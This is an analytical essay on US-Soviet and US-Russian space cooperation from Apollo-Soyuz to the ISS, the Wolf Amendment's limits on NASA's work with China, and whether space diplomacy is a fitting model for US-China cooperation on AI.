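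The two countries first planned to dock an Apollo with a Soviet space station, Salyut. In April 1972 the Soviets proposed using a smaller spacecraft, Soyuz, instead. They said that adding a second docking port to Salyut would be too difficult and expensive. Low thought this was probably true, but he wondered whether the real reason was that NASA could not offer a Skylab visit in return. On 24 May, at a summit in Moscow, Nixon and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, signed a five-year agreement on space cooperation. It provided for a test flight in 1975 and promised that later crewed spacecraft from both countries would be able to dock with each other.

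### How Apollo-Soyuz worked

Earlier spacecraft docked by pushing a probe on one craft into a cone on the other, so two craft with probes could not join. The engineers replaced the probe and cone with matching rings, an idea that NASA's Caldwell Johnson had proposed in 1963. Each ring had three guides that stood out like petals. The active craft extended its ring while the passive craft kept its ring retracted. As they met, the guides slid between one another and lined up the rings, latches caught, and shock absorbers absorbed the remaining motion. The active craft then pulled in its ring until the two hulls locked together with an airtight seal. Because either craft could take the active role, either could in principle rescue the other.

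Each country could design its own docking mechanism, and they had to compromise only on the parts that touched. NASA used hydraulic shock absorbers, while the Soviet designer, Vladimir Syromiatnikov, used gears, ball screws and motors. They did have to agree on the number of guides, for example, because the Americans had started with four and the Soviets with three.

The difference in cabin air was a harder problem. Apollo's crew breathed nearly pure oxygen at 258 millimetres of mercury, about a third of the pressure at sea level. Soyuz normally carried ordinary air at 760 millimetres. A cosmonaut who moved straight from Soyuz to Apollo would have risked decompression sickness, in which nitrogen dissolved in the body forms bubbles, as it can in a diver who surfaces too fast. Breathing pure oxygen beforehand clears the nitrogen but takes hours.

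NASA therefore built a docking module, a cylinder about three metres long that served as both a corridor and an airlock. Apollo carried it into orbit. To visit Soyuz, astronauts entered the module, closed the hatch behind them and let in nitrogen until the pressure matched that on the Soviet side before opening the far hatch. They reversed the process on the way back.

According to Ezell and Ezell, the Soviets also suggested lowering the pressure in Soyuz while the craft were joined, which removed the need for long sessions of breathing oxygen. Orbital Focus reports that the cabin was at 540 millimetres of mercury on launch day. The pressure therefore fell to about half its starting level when someone crossed into Apollo, rather than to a third, as it would have from the normal Soyuz atmosphere.

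Both craft took off on 15 July 1975 and docked two days later. Thomas Stafford, the American commander, shook hands with Alexei Leonov, his Soviet counterpart, through the open hatch. The crews spent nearly two days together and carried out five joint experiments, according to NASA. The craft then separated and docked again with the Soviet mechanism in the active role.

### What the engineers told each other

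The most important disclosure came four years before the flight, after three cosmonauts died in June 1971 as their Soyuz 11 capsule returned to Earth. American doctors worried that a long stay in space might have killed them, which would have threatened NASA's own plans. The cause also mattered to NASA because its astronauts would soon be boarding a Soyuz. Soviet officials told NASA with unusual frankness that the capsule had lost its air and that the men, who were not wearing pressure suits, had suffocated.

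The Soviets kept quiet about their future plans. Konstantin Bushuyev, their project director, agreed to resume talks on future docking systems but would not name a date, and Syromiatnikov would not describe his country's next spacecraft. Moscow promised to answer American proposals in June 1974, then postponed its reply to September and later put it off indefinitely. Secrecy also led the Soviets to misread the Americans. They could not believe that the United States had no long-term space station programme, and kept asking about dockings with Skylabs that NASA did not plan to build.

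Each country launched its own spacecraft on its own rocket, so neither had to reveal how its rockets worked. But a CIA bulletin held by the National Security Archive reported that Soviet specialists showed "great interest" in American spacesuits and hoped to buy several. The CIA noted that a similar suit might have saved the Soyuz 11 crew and that the Soviets would need one to land on the Moon. Buying the suits could therefore have both protected Soviet crews and helped the Soviet Union compete with the United States.

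Everyday work was slow. According to Ezell and Ezell, the American chairman of one working group wrote in July that "translations cannot be trusted", and a colleague found diagrams and pictures useful. Safety concerns caused political trouble. In August 1974 another Soyuz failed to dock with a Salyut, and Senator William Proxmire called for a serious re-examination of the joint flight. In April 1975, three months before the joint flight, a Soyuz launch ended in an emergency landing.

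In December 1977, two former astronauts were still arguing about the exchange. Harrison Schmitt thought the United States had learned about Soviet spaceflight without giving away any meaningful technology. Walter Cunningham thought "we were had!" The docking design supports Schmitt's view, because the two sides shared measurements and test results more than manufacturing methods. But the Soviets also gained practice in working with NASA's managers, which is harder to value.

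### Decline and renewal

After Apollo-Soyuz, the two countries planned to dock an American shuttle with a Soviet Salyut station by 1981. In October 1976 NASA refused to sign a formal agreement because a presidential election was weeks away. The governments renewed their 1972 agreement in May 1977, and that December the Soviets handed over technical data on their new station, Salyut 6. But President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, worried about losing technology to the Soviets, and the administration objected to Soviet human rights abuses. In September 1978 NASA announced that it had postponed the project indefinitely. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the project, though Washington had begun looking for a way to withdraw more than a year earlier.

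President Ronald Reagan let the cooperation agreement lapse in 1982 to protest Soviet pressure on Poland. The worsening relations of those years affected cooperation on crewed flight but had little effect on joint work in biology, so the National Security Archive is only partly right to describe space cooperation as "seemingly untouched" by them. Soviet satellites had carried American life-science experiments since November 1975, and another did so in December 1983, when no agreement was in force. The biologists' work was cheaper than a shuttle mission and much less visible, which probably helped it survive.

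Reagan's attempt to restart crewed cooperation shows how easily a political crisis could stop such missions. In 1984 he proposed a simulated space rescue, and Congress urged him to renew the old agreement. He planned to use a speech in March 1985 to invite the Soviets to a joint mission. One option, *Aviation Week* reported, was to send a shuttle to help repair the Soviet space station Salyut 7, which had just lost power. After Soviet guards in East Germany shot and killed an American officer, Reagan removed the invitation from his speech. Cosmonauts repaired the station themselves that summer.

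Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power that same month. Negotiations began in October 1986, and in April 1987 the two countries signed a new agreement covering 16 projects, with joint working groups in five areas of science. It left out crewed missions. In July 1991, Gorbachev and President George Bush agreed to resume them, with an American living on the Soviet space station Mir and a cosmonaut flying on the shuttle.

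### Why Russia joined the space station

By 1993 the United States and Russia could each barely afford their space station plans. Congress was tired of paying for Freedom, NASA's planned station, and a proposal to cancel it failed by one vote in the House of Representatives that June. Russia had inherited Mir, long experience of keeping crews in orbit and plans for a successor, Mir-2, but its economy was collapsing. On 2 September, Vice President Al Gore and Russia's prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, agreed to begin the first phase of a joint station programme. A plan dated 1 November merged Mir-2 with the American design, and Europe, Japan and Canada, already partners in Freedom, stayed in the project.

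Washington also wanted to keep Russian rocket engineers at home. Their pay had lost most of its value, and countries that wanted missiles could offer them work. In late 1992 Russian authorities at a Moscow airport stopped a group of missile specialists bound for North Korea. In July 1993, under threat of American sanctions, Russia agreed not to pass rocket-engine technology to India. On the day Gore and Chernomyrdin agreed on the station, Russia also promised to observe international limits on missile exports. A June 1994 contract paid the Russian space agency $400 million, about $305 million for joint work on Mir and $95 million for goods and services for the new station.

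The policy had mixed results. The contract gave Russian engineers legal work, though nobody can know how many would have left without the American money. Some Russian organisations still helped Iran's missile programme later in the decade, and in 2000 Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia for the station in response.

Sharing Mir also let the partners practise working together. American shuttles docked with it nine times between 1995 and 1998, using a Russian docking mechanism that Syromiatnikov had developed from his 1975 design. Stafford, the American commander in 1975, led a task force that reviewed the plans.

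### How the station divides propulsion and power

The ISS orbits about 400 kilometres up, where traces of air slow it and gradually lower its orbit, so it needs engines to push it back up. NASA's plan of September 1993 assigned propulsion to Russian vehicles and made Soyuz the crew's lifeboat. On the station as built, the engines of the Russian module Zvezda and of Russian cargo ships raise the orbit and steer the station away from debris.

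Large American solar arrays generate most of the International Space Station's electricity and supply part of the Russian section. American gyroscopes keep the station pointing the right way without using fuel, but they can absorb only so much turning force before thrusters, usually Russian ones, have to relieve them. This design is an example of codependence, in which neither partner can run a joint project without the other.

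At first, the two countries' dependence on each other caused delays and extra costs. Russia's Zvezda module reached orbit in July 2000, about two years late, largely because Russia was short of money, and no crew could live on the station until it arrived. NASA had paid for a backup propulsion module in case Zvezda never came. The dependence later helped NASA. When the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003 and the remaining shuttles stopped flying for more than two years, Russia's Soyuz spacecraft carried the crews. Soyuz was again the only way to get crews to the station from the shuttle's retirement in 2011 until the American company SpaceX began flying astronauts in 2020.

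The United States and Russia now need each other less to run the International Space Station than they once did. SpaceX ended Russia's monopoly on crew transport, and American cargo ships have raised the station's orbit several times since 2022. But replacing all of Russia's propulsion would still be hard, and the Russian section could not easily detach and operate alone.

### The station after Crimea and Ukraine

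When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted work on the International Space Station. Dmitry Rogozin, Russia's deputy prime minister in charge of space, suggested that the Americans could reach the station with a trampoline, but Russian Soyuz spacecraft kept carrying American astronauts there.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strained the partnership further. Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. But that July, NASA and Roscosmos agreed to keep flying some of each other's crew members, so that each section of the station would have someone trained to run it if one country's spacecraft stopped flying. Rogozin's successor said Russia would leave after 2024, but in 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028.

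Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, visited Russia's launch site at Baikonur in July 2026, the first NASA chief to do so in eight years. ABC News' *NASA chief visits Russia's space launchpad for U.S.-Russian crew launch* (2026) reports that he watched an American and two Russians leave for the International Space Station (ISS) on a Soyuz. Roscosmos then announced that the partners would operate the ISS through 2030, and the Russian government said they had a joint plan to end the station's flight late that year. Air leaks on the ageing station had recently strained relations between the two agencies, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). In October, Roscosmos extended the exchange of crew seats to 2030, saying the Americans had requested it. Russia was also discussing with its partners whether to keep the station until 2032,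 according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Rusya ve ABD'nin ISS'ye karşılıklı uçuş programı 2030'a uzatıldı* (2026).

The two countries have no comparable project to follow it. Isaacman said the July talks touched on shared technical standards for their future stations. Denis Manturov, Russia's first deputy prime minister, told the Russian news agency Sputnik that he saw potential for joint work on docking mechanisms and communications for lunar missions, and that Russia especially valued the two countries' ability to help each other in emergencies. Engineers discussed similar ideas in Moscow in 1970.

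### Did cooperation ease the rivalry?

Clayton Swope of CSIS thinks that Apollo-Soyuz began to reduce tensions and build trust. He also argues that détente did not produce the mission, because scientists and officials had been laying its foundations since the late 1950s. He is partly right about this, since engineers did start work on a common docking system before the 1972 summit, but they were planning for future spacecraft. Kissinger's instruction led them to work on a specific mission, and the summit set its date. *International Cooperation during the Space Race* (Cross, 2022) argues that leaders in the 1960s sincerely looked for ways to end the Cold War and used space diplomacy as one of them. Kennedy's repeated offers support this, though his sincerity did not guarantee that they would succeed.

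Joint work in space does not appear to have eased the rivalry, because other events can explain the improvements in relations that followed it. The Cuban Missile Crisis came four months after the agreement of June 1962. Within months of Apollo-Soyuz, the two countries were backing opposite sides in Angola's civil war. Relations improved most in the late 1980s, when the two countries had no joint crewed programme, and Gorbachev's reforms and arms control explain that improvement far better than joint biology experiments do. Sharing a space station later did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Relations might have been worse without cooperation, but there is little evidence that they would have been.

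Politics clearly affected cooperation in space. Détente turned docking research into the Apollo-Soyuz flight, concerns about human rights and technology stalled plans for a second flight, and Gorbachev's rise made a new agreement possible. But earlier cooperation also made later cooperation easier. When leaders wanted a joint station in 1993, they had engineers who had worked together before and a docking system derived from the one used on Apollo-Soyuz.

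The ISS partnership has outlasted the friendly relations that produced it, mainly because neither the United States nor Russia could leave without losing a working station. NASA and Roscosmos had also discussed a Russian part in Artemis, the American programme to return to the Moon, but neither agency depended on the other there yet. Those plans collapsed, and Roscosmos turned to China.

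## Why have the United States and China cooperated so little in space?

No Chinese astronaut has visited the International Space Station, and no American spacecraft has docked with a Chinese one. Russia agreed in 2021 to build a lunar base with China, while NASA must notify Congress before making even small arrangements with Beijing. In the 1990s, however, American companies launched satellites on Chinese rockets, and the scandal that followed has shaped how Congress treats China's space programme.

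### American satellites on Chinese rockets

The Reagan administration agreed in 1988 to let China launch American-made satellites. The loss of the shuttle *Challenger* two years earlier had left satellite owners short of rockets, and China's were cheap. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Congress banned such launches unless the president granted a waiver. A Chinese rocket first carried an American-made satellite in April 1990, and Presidents Bush and Clinton both granted waivers.

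Two accidents turned this trade into a security scandal. In January 1995 a Long March rocket exploded while carrying a satellite built by the American company Hughes. In February 1996 another crashed near its launch site, destroying a satellite from Space Systems/Loral and killing at least six people on the ground. Insurers wanted outside experts to examine the second failure before they covered more launches, so Loral led a review. Chinese engineers had blamed a broken wire in one part of the guidance system. The reviewers doubted this and suggested another part, where the Chinese then found the fault. Loral gave China the review's findings without an export licence.

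A House committee led by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, investigated both cases. The Cox report, published in May 1999, concluded that Hughes and Loral had helped China make its rockets more reliable and that what China learned could also improve its missiles. Khrushchev had made the same point about shared rocket technology in 1962. The report's most sensational charge, that China had stolen the designs of American nuclear warheads, concerned weapons laboratories and had little to do with space. Members of both parties approved the report unanimously, but in December 1999 scholars at Stanford University argued that some of its conclusions went beyond its evidence. Loral settled the government's charges for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

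Congress tightened the export rules before the report became public. An October 1998 law put commercial satellites on the State Department's munitions list. American-made satellites soon stopped flying on Chinese rockets. A European manufacturer began building satellites without American parts, and China launched one in 2007. Washington relaxed the rules for most countries in 2014 but kept the ban on China.

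### The Wolf Amendment

President Barack Obama wanted more contact with China in space, and NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, visited the country in October 2010 to discuss it. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who soon took charge of the House subcommittee that writes NASA's budget, objected. *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025) gives two accounts of the resulting ban on bilateral cooperation between NASA and China. Dan Hart, a former space executive who favours repeal, traces the ban to a personal dispute and cites Bolden's recollection that Wolf threatened to "make us pay" for the trip. Dean Cheng, an analyst of China's military and space programmes who would keep the ban, stresses Wolf's concern for human rights and says that Bolden had refused to brief Congress on his visits. China had also alarmed other countries in January 2007 by destroying one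 of its own satellites with a missile, which left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit.

The amendment's version for the 2026 fiscal year, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) in January, bars NASA and the White House science office from using their funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China". The ban also covers Chinese-owned companies, and a separate clause stops NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors at its facilities.

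Congress can authorise an exception by passing a law. Otherwise, the agency must consult the FBI and certify that the activity carries no risk of giving China technology or information with security or economic implications. It must also certify that its staff will not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. The agency must send the certification to Congress's appropriations committees and the FBI at least 30 days before the activity, with the agenda, main participants, place and date. The text makes the agency responsible for certifying, although Wolf and some later commentators say the FBI does it.

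The Wolf Amendment restricts only bilateral activities, so NASA officials can meet Chinese officials at the United Nations or at international conferences. Caltech's *Wolf Amendment For NASA Funding and Work With JPL* advises staff that the restrictions do not affect communication with Chinese government organisations if a third country takes part. University scientists with NASA grants face tighter limits on direct work. According to Case Western Reserve University's *NASA Restrictions on Bilateral Activities with China*, they may not share NASA-funded data directly with Chinese universities or publish papers with them bilaterally.

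Officials have sometimes read the ban more broadly than Wolf, its author, did. In 2013 NASA turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on planets around other stars. Wolf wrote to Bolden that the law did not restrict individuals unless they represented the Chinese government, and NASA reversed its decision.

The amendment is not permanent law, but Congress has renewed it in annual spending bills for 15 years, under majorities of both parties. By mid-August, before the 2026 fiscal year ended, Congress had passed a stopgap funding bill, and such bills normally carry existing conditions forward. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7273* (2026), a NASA bill introduced early in the year, would repeat the restriction and extend it to the National Space Council, which advises the president. Committee leaders from both chambers agreed on a compromise NASA bill on 8 December. The House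 Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Congressional Leaders Announce Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement on NASA Authorization* (2026) does not list the China clause among the bill's key provisions, but the restriction in annual spending bills does not depend on the NASA bill.

Enforcement has become stricter. In September 2025 NASA began barring Chinese citizens, including those with American visas, from its buildings and networks. In May 2026 the House Select Committee on China published *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, which contrasts fewer than 50 certifications since 2011 with hundreds of NASA-supported papers that appeared to come from bilateral work with Chinese institutions. According to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*, NASA will withhold further funding instalments from a project that still involves people affiliated with a Chinese institution.

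The White House budget office has proposed a rule on research grants that would in effect extend the ban to every federal agency, according to Washington Post findings reported in Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). The proposal drew nearly half a million public comments, and about 88% of the 50,000 that the Post analysed were negative. The stopgap funding law delayed the rule from October to December.

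### What contact there has been

The State Department, which the amendment does not bind, opened a civil space dialogue with China's space agency in Beijing in September 2015. The two sides met again in Washington in October 2016 and in Beijing in 2017. The talks covered subjects such as debris and satellite data but led to no joint mission.

A Chinese experiment did reach the ISS in June 2017. The Beijing Institute of Technology paid NanoRacks, a company in Houston, to carry a small device there for studying how radiation damages DNA. Because the arrangement was commercial, NASA did not have to make an agreement with China.

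The Chang'e-4 landing of January 2019, the first on the far side of the Moon, shows how certification can work. NASA hoped to use its Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter to study the dust thrown up by the landing, and China told NASA when and where the craft would land. The orbiter could not be in the best position for the landing, but it photographed the site about four weeks later. The encyclopedia article *Wolf Amendment* describes this as work that Congress approved, but NASA, in the statement the article quotes, said only that it had made the required certification to Congress. The agencies also agreed to share any significant findings with scientists worldwide, so China received no private benefit from them.

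Access to Moon rock took longer. Chang'e-5 brought back 1.7 kilograms of it in December 2020. In late 2023, after certifying the plan to Congress, NASA told American researchers that they could apply to study it. In April 2025 China announced loans to institutions in six countries, including the United States, according to Xinhua's *How is China exploring space together with the world?* (2026). The American recipients were Brown University and Stony Brook University. Hart, who mistakenly attributes the samples to the later Chang'e-6 mission, asks whether anyone really thought that receiving rocks from China could endanger national security. The loans support his point, since China was providing material the Americans did not have.

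The most regular contact is about avoiding collisions. The US military tracks objects in orbit and warns other operators, including China, when two objects may pass too close to each other. It used to send these warnings through China's foreign ministry, but in 2015 the two governments set up a more direct link. NASA also exchanged orbital data with China in early 2021, when both had spacecraft at Mars.

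Having a link did not guarantee that the two countries would use it. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice moved to avoid SpaceX's Starlink satellites. The United States replied that the risk had not reached its threshold for an emergency warning and that it knew of no Chinese attempt to get in touch. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, a NASA official, said that China's space agency had for the first time contacted NASA about a possible collision, advising it to hold its satellite still and offering to move China's own.

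### Two programmes for the same part of the Moon

Both countries want a base near the Moon's south pole, where permanently shadowed craters hold ice. The American programme, Artemis, sent astronauts round the Moon on Artemis II in the first half of 2026. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security and Enforcement* (2026) calls the flight successful. The compromise NASA bill sets a goal of landing astronauts in 2028 and prioritises developing the first parts of an outpost by the end of 2030.

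China intends to land its own astronauts on the Moon by 2030 and to complete a basic version of the International Lunar Research Station (ILRS) by about 2035. Two robotic missions, Chang'e-7 and Chang'e-8, will prepare for the station. China had planned to launch Chang'e-7 in 2026, but Xinhua still described it as a future mission in late November. It is due to carry six foreign instruments. By Xinhua's count, 17 countries and international organisations have joined the ILRS, along with more than 50 research institutions.

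Artemis has the support of more countries. By August 2024, 43 countries, including the United States, had signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space, and more have signed since. Hart notes in the Atlantic Council's *The case for the United States and China working together in space* that China and Russia have not signed. Countries can join both groups, as Thailand and Senegal have.

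The two programmes may still get in each other's way. Few places near the pole have both long hours of sunlight and nearby ice, and a lander's exhaust can blow dust onto distant equipment. The Outer Space Treaty bars both countries from claiming a site and would require them to consult about such interference. NASA can discuss landing plans with China through the United Nations, but direct talks with China's space agency would need a certification each time.

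### Did the ban protect anything?

Supporters say the ban keeps American technology out of a space programme in which the army has a central role. Critics answer that China built its own station anyway and that the United States gave up a chance to learn about China's plans and influence its behaviour. Hart adds that export controls and the limits in the US-China Science and Technology Agreement already protect sensitive work.

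The ban may have hardened Chinese attitudes, but it probably did not cause China to build its own space station. Hart argues that exclusion from the ISS strengthened China's resolve to build one. Cheng replies that China's leaders approved a plan in September 1992 whose third step was a station. China expressed interest in joining the ISS in October 2007, so it might have joined and still built its own. But it approved the present station in 2010, the year before the ban, with a target of about 2020, and finished it in late 2022. If China had sped up in response to the ban, it should have finished early.

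The claim that the ban protects technology is harder to test because nobody can observe the secrets that would have leaked without it. Investigators could compare the number of proven transfers before and after 2011 at NASA and at agencies that had no such rule, adjusting for how much sensitive work each agency does. The Select Committee's count of papers cannot replace that comparison. Its researchers found more than 2,000 publications over ten years, but some only used NASA's public data, and the committee says the hundreds that concern it include "potential" violations. Joint authorship also does not show that anyone transferred anything sensitive.

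A stronger case involves the University of Delaware, which settled with the Justice Department in 2024 after failing to disclose a professor's Chinese government affiliations on a NASA grant. The committee found that the professor had also led scientific work on a Chinese radar satellite, apparently while doing research with American funding. To show a transfer, investigators would need to trace a method from the NASA project into the satellite.

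If the committee is right that hundreds of bilateral projects went ahead without certification, the ban protected less than its supporters hoped and prevented less scientific contact than its critics suggest.

Europe offers the best comparison for testing whether the Wolf Amendment has reduced NASA's insight into China's space program, because no similar law restricts the European Space Agency. Two of the agency's astronauts trained at sea with Chinese crews in 2017, and it worked with the Chinese Academy of Sciences on a satellite to study the solar wind. If contact brings insight, European officials should have predicted Chinese plans and delays better than NASA did. Researchers could check this against forecasts from the time. Europe's experience also shows that repealing the amendment would not guarantee joint crews. In January 2023 the agency's head said that it had neither the money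 nor the political approval to send astronauts to the Chinese station, Tiangong.

Muhammad Zeeshan Ali of Pakistan became the first foreigner to board Tiangong, China's space station, on 25 November 2026, and he landed five days later, according to People's Daily's *Why some Western narratives rush to cast China's first joint spaceflight mission* (2026). The flight brought China prestige, but it is weak evidence that the ban reduced Washington's influence, because Pakistan and China had worked together on satellites for years and NASA could have offered Pakistan a flight without breaking the amendment.

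The collision warnings may be better evidence of influence over China itself. After years of receiving American warnings, China sent one of its own and offered to move its satellite. Advocates of contact would predict this, though China's improved ability to track satellites could also explain it. The case for influence will be stronger if China starts giving such warnings routinely, even when relations are bad.

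### A proposal for docking and rescue

Clayton Swope of CSIS proposed in July 2025 that the United States invite China into a joint initiative on the safety of human spaceflight. Engineers would confirm that American spacecraft can dock with Chinese ones, including the Tiangong space station, and the two countries would develop shared rescue procedures, which would become more valuable once both had people on the Moon. To limit technology transfer, the work would involve only equipment and skills that China already has. Swope does not expect the initiative to resolve wider disputes, but hopes that it might build some trust and perhaps make a trade deal more attractive. Apollo-Soyuz gives limited support to that hope, so the main argument for the proposal is safety.

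Docking American and Chinese spacecraft would be easier to engineer than the Apollo-Soyuz docking was in 1975. The ISS partners published a docking standard in 2010 that anyone can use, and China's docking mechanism closely resembles a Russian one derived from the Apollo-Soyuz design. The ISS and China's Tiangong station both use ordinary air at close to sea-level pressure, so crews would not need an airlock like the one that joined Apollo to Soyuz.

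The stations' different orbits are a bigger obstacle. The ISS circles the Earth at an angle of about 51.6 degrees to the equator and Tiangong at about 41.5 degrees. To move from one orbit to the other, a spacecraft must change its velocity by 2v sin(θ/2), where v is its speed and θ is the angle between the orbits. At 7.7 kilometres per second, a ten-degree change requires about 1.3 kilometres per second, even if the orbits are otherwise aligned. A Soyuz carries enough fuel for roughly 0.4 kilometres per second. A spacecraft docked at one station therefore could not reach the other to help, and a rescue craft would have to launch from the ground.

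Being able to dock with each other's spacecraft could still matter in an emergency. In November 2025 a Chinese crew found cracks in a window of their return craft and went home in the ship that had brought their replacements. The three astronauts left on Tiangong had no safe way down for 11 days, until China launched an uncrewed spacecraft. An American capsule that could dock there would have given them another way home, provided one was ready to fly.

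Hart similarly proposes a rescue working group between NASA and China's civil space agency, followed by agreements on lunar navigation, communications and supplies. In 2024, Hart called for repealing the Wolf Amendment, but by 2025 wanted the two countries to reach new agreements first, because repealing it unilaterally would look like a concession.

Cheng points out that China's civil space agency is not NASA's true counterpart. A separate office under a senior army officer runs China's crewed flights, so a useful rescue group would have to include the military. Congress would struggle to accept that, but docking tests would require the two sides to share only the dimensions and loads of the parts that touch, much as they did for the Apollo-Soyuz docking in 1975.

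NASA could try to certify such meetings under the present law. A rescue would be harder to certify, because astronauts losing air cannot wait for a 30-day notice period. Congress could add a standing exemption for emergencies and emergency drills while leaving the rest of the amendment in place.

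## Does the comparison with space hold for AI?

The history of space includes both competition and cooperation, so people on opposite sides of the AI debate can cite it. Supporters of cooperation point to Apollo-Soyuz and the International Space Station, while people who want the United States to win the AI race point to the Moon landing.

### Who compares AI with space

The economist Stephen Roach makes the most detailed case for using the ISS as a model in *From Russia With Love*, published in May 2026. He gives three reasons why the station has lasted. Its partners designed it to make them depend on each other, with Russia providing propulsion and the United States providing power. Crews and engineers worked so closely that they identified with the station more than with their own countries. Both governments had also put in so much that leaving would have meant a heavy loss. Roach thinks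 joint projects in AI, quantum computing and nuclear fusion could work the same way.

Roach would build on the science agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979. The two governments renewed it for five years in December 2024, but in a weaker form that leaves out private companies, universities and new technologies such as AI. He wants to bring these back, make the agreement binding, and add shared datasets and joint infrastructure.

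Codependence is the best supported of Roach's reasons. The Apollo-Soyuz engineers worked together closely for nearly five years, but either country could fly without the other, and their plans for a second mission fell through. The ISS partners also worked closely, but neither could run the station alone, and they stayed together after Russia invaded Ukraine. Two cases can't settle the matter, especially since the Soviet Union collapsed between them. Roach is less convincing when he attributes the difficulty of leaving to sunk costs, because money already spent is gone whether a partner stays or leaves. NASA kept buying seats on Soyuz after 2011 because it had no other way to reach a station it still wanted to use.

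In January 2026 ZNetwork, a left-wing American website, published an essay that treats Kennedy's offers to Khrushchev as a precedent for answering China. Its author notes that Washington is now receiving proposals rather than making them. Premier Li Qiang suggested a world organisation for AI cooperation three days after Trump announced his AI plan in July 2025, and took a further plan to the United Nations that September. The parallel is fairly close, since Kennedy also made his first offers while his country was behind. But he listed projects that two space agencies could start on, whereas Li invited the whole world to join an organisation. Kennedy never got a joint Moon landing but did get an exchange of weather data, which suggests starting with the most routine projects.

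David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology, draws the opposite lesson. In July 2025, Sacks (2025) likened Trump's declaration of an AI race to Kennedy's declaration of a space race. He infers that the government should regulate lightly. A year later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard Frontend Code Arena. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks called this "concerning" and renewed the case for a hands-off approach. Trump similarly said in a December 2025 executive order that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", Fortune (2026) reported.

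Apollo is an odd precedent for that policy, because it was run by a government agency, NASA, which at its peak received more than 4% of the federal budget. The Diplomat's *The AI Race* (2025) instead compares Apollo with China's ambitions in AI. That comparison has problems too. Technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin told CFR that China's government neither knew nor cared about DeepSeek until the company had succeeded.

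Chinese writers mostly object to the comparison, usually with Sputnik in mind. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Western commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". Zhou (2025), in *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, connects that phrase with the arms race, noting that the Soviet Union tested intercontinental missiles the same year it launched Sputnik. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejects the phrase as Cold War thinking and presents Chinese technology as a gift to humanity, though its list of Chinese breakthroughs includes hypersonic systems, which are mainly weapons. It also says that the Cold War blocs walled off their core technologies, but omits what NASA and Soviet engineers shared.

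In the South China Morning Post article *To avoid the folly of a US-China space race*, Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, cites US-Soviet cooperation as a model for space, but not for AI. Chinese writers may be wary of the comparison because it casts China as the Soviet Union, which lost the Moon race and later collapsed.

### Testing the comparison

The table compares joint American work with Moscow in space with possible joint work with Beijing on AI.

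| Feature | Space | AI | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One mission or one station | A general technology with countless uses | Harder, unless partners choose one project |
| Builders | Public agencies and their contractors | Mostly private companies | Harder |
| Ties between partners | Hardware that works only when joined | Software that either partner can copy | Much harder |
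| Visibility | Launches and dockings are easy to see | Training runs are hidden | Harder to check |
| Stakes | Mainly prestige | Profit and military power | Harder |
| Danger | To a few astronauts | Possibly to everyone | More reason to cooperate, but less agreement on the danger |
| Partners | Unequal in money, with different skills | Close in models, unequal in computing power | Little difference |

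The difference in scope affects when governments might cooperate. The Moon race had a finish line, and NASA turned to joint projects with Moscow soon after crossing it. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. Graylin's interviewer similarly doubted that anyone ever won the electricity race. Graylin said the lead on AI tests changes hands every week or two. If so, governments that wait for the race to end before they cooperate could wait indefinitely.

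The stakes make this worse. Two countries could share the prestige when television showed an astronaut and a cosmonaut shaking hands, but customers are harder to share. According to Werbach, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan described the American aim as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware". Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes, so Krishnan was talking about market share. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, reports that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, grew from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. One marketplace is a narrow sample, but the figures show that American and Chinese models are competing for customers. The military stakes of AI and space differ less. Sacks says that the United States must win in AI to remain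 "the leading economic and military power" (Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025)), but Sputnik also frightened Americans because the rocket that launched it could carry a nuclear warhead.

NASA could commit its own engineers to a joint mission, but the White House has no frontier AI laboratory of its own. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the risks best while governments have the power to act. The US government can stop a company, as it did in June 2026 when the Commerce Department made Anthropic take a model offline. It would be harder to make Anthropic teach Chinese officials what it knows, and the company would have good reason to be careful. In the closest case from space, Loral's review of a Chinese rocket failure helped solve a real safety problem but led to charges against the company.

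### Why software weakens codependence

Software is the biggest problem for Roach's argument. A partner that leaves a joint AI project can keep a complete copy of the model, while a partner that leaves the ISS keeps only some modules that fly badly on their own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project is worth 10 points to each government while both take part, but a political crisis reduces the value of staying to 5. Both governments would stay in the ISS if leaving were worth 1, but both would leave the AI project if leaving with a copy were worth 8.

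A copied model loses value as newer models overtake it, which can happen within months. If the copy were soon worth only 4, the governments would stay in the joint project after all. But the copy would lose value that quickly only if the joint team improved the model much faster than either country could alone, and both countries have companies that could keep developing the copy.

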